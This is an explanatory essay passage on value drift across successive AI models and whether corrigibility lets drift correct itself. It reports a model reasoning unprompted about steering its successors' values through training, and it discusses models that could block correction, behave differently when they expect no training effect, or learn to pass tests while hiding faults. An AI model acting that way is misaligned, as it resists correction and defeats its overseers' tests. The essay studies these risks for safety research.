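So far the models have played no part in deciding what they pass on. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026) reports a case in which one might. Højmark and Newman, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, were reading records of routine tests of the language model GLM-5.3 when they noticed that it occasionally reasoned about how its actions might shape later models through training. It did this unprompted, and the test scenarios didn't mention training.

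In these examples, GLM-5.3 appeared to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could preserve goals the developers did not want. Their best guess is that this reasoning grew out of the model's habit of thinking about how a task is set up and rewarded, which it acquired in reinforcement learning.

A model that behaved honestly in training partly to keep its successors honest could slow drift. It could equally block a correction if the developers decided that its idea of honesty was mistaken. If a model behaves well because it expects its answers to affect training, comparing it with the original is also less informative, because it may behave differently when it doesn't expect them to.

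The report gives examples but doesn't show that this reasoning has changed any successor. Højmark and Newman want researchers to look for it throughout training, not only in the finished model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. Such measurements could reveal a consistent pressure before it had affected many successors.

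### Whether drift can correct itself

Paul Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* (2017) gives the main reason for optimism. Christiano calls an AI system corrigible if it helps people find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. Most agents would want to build successors that share their own preferences, including any distortions, but a corrigible agent would want successors that share its *overseer's* preferences. Even if it understood those preferences imperfectly, it would know that the overseer wants it to understand them better, so each version would help repair the drift it inherited. Christiano compares the process to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep leads back to the path, rather than on a balance beam.

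How far values drift depends on how much drift each new version adds and how much it removes. If each version adds one unit of drift but removes 10% of what has built up, the total levels off at 10 units. Without any removal, it would reach 50 units after fifty versions.

Christiano adds the condition that drift must not become large enough to disrupt corrigibility itself. Suppose each version adds one unit of drift and removes a share of what has built up, and that this share falls steadily as drift grows, from 10% at the start to zero at 60 units. Drift then levels off near 13 units, and only a sudden jump past 47 would make it keep growing. But if the share reaches zero at 30 units, no version ever removes more than 0.75 units, which is less than it adds, so drift never levels off. The two systems correct themselves about equally well at first, so it would be hard to tell them apart by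 their early behaviour.

The more basic objection is that the judge evaluating any correction has itself drifted. A system can correct its drift only if it notices a difference between what it does and what its overseer wants. If its understanding of what the overseer wants has also drifted, it underestimates the difference or misses it entirely.

Christiano answers that the important judgments are easy. A system doesn't need a precise account of human values to predict that people want the off switch to work or don't want to be misled, and he expects more capable systems to predict this better. His view is plausible for flagrant cases, and one result from Dang and colleagues supports it a little. When the instructions explicitly forbade destruction, their student models destroyed something in at most 3% of trials in nearly every configuration. The models still followed a clear order even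 though their defaults had changed, but someone would have had to notice the change before giving that order.

Christiano's argument also assumes a living overseer whose preferences the system keeps consulting, which gives its values a reference point outside the system. In a closed loop, the only overseer is an earlier model, so what the overseer wants can change with every version.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that the process would fail even with people involved. Developers test a system and fix the faults they find, but this works only for faults that appear in testing. The essay compares the task to building a cargo ship that has to survive an ocean storm after ten years at sea, when the builders can test it only on a lake. They would quickly fix every leak they found there, but would then need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.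 AI developers have no comparable theory of how a system will change after years of research and self-modification. Being willing to help isn't enough for the system to supply one, since it too would be speculating about its future self. Training a model on examples of its visible faults may also teach it to pass the tests while leaving the cause in place, which removes the evidence that something is wrong.

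The essay concludes that this route to safe AI is "near guaranteed to fail". This conclusion goes further than its argument supports, because the estimate comes from imagining faults that tests would miss and judging by intuition how likely they are. The essay admits that this method could overestimate the risk. But it is right on the narrower point that willingness to accept correction doesn't help with a fault that neither the system nor its developers can detect.

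### Drift and moral learning

Some changes in values are improvements. Suppose an early version of a medical AI assistant discloses a patient's diagnosis to a spouse who asks, and a later version refuses. The assistant might have changed because patients explained how disclosure had harmed them, or because refusals happened to score well with its judge. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so comparing the later version with the original can't show whether the change was moral learning or drift.

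Whether a change in values is learning or drift depends on what caused it. A useful test is whether the change would still have happened if the reasons for it had been bad. If the assistant would have stopped disclosing even if patients had not objected, it learned nothing about patients. The people affected should also be able to examine the reasons and reject them. The predecessor's approval is weaker evidence that a change was justified, because each version might approve of the next even if the first would have strongly disapproved of the last.

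Developers don't intend their current standards to be permanent. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, by the research organisation Forethought, notes that OpenAI writes its behavioural specification for models at most three months ahead, and that Anthropic expects the constitution that guides Claude to change in important ways. Forethought argues that the standards set for today's models will still have a large influence on later, more powerful ones. It is concerned that a provisional choice could persist because nobody revisits it, which is the opposite of drift.

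As a fixed reference, a developer can keep the original model, its answers to a set of difficult cases, and the verdicts of people who read those answers. It can then measure how far any successor has moved on those cases, however gradual the change. A written constitution is also a fixed reference because its exact words stay the same.

A record of the original model's rules and test cases can't ensure that a later model applies the rules in the same way. Two versions could both accept the rule "do not deceive users" but differ in whether they classify a flattering omission as deception. The record also omits traits that nobody thought to test and situations that arose after the developer chose the cases. If the original model itself serves as the permanent judge, more capable successors may make mistakes that it can't detect. Keeping successors strictly faithful to the original would also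 preserve anything it got wrong.

A developer can reduce some of these problems by keeping the reference cases out of both training and the gate, so that successors aren't trained or selected to satisfy them. People then need to read a sample of the answers, since a related model used to grade them might have drifted in the same way. If they decide to change a standard, they can record the old version, the new one and the reasons. A later developer could then tell which differences from the original were deliberate, and would know to investigate the rest.
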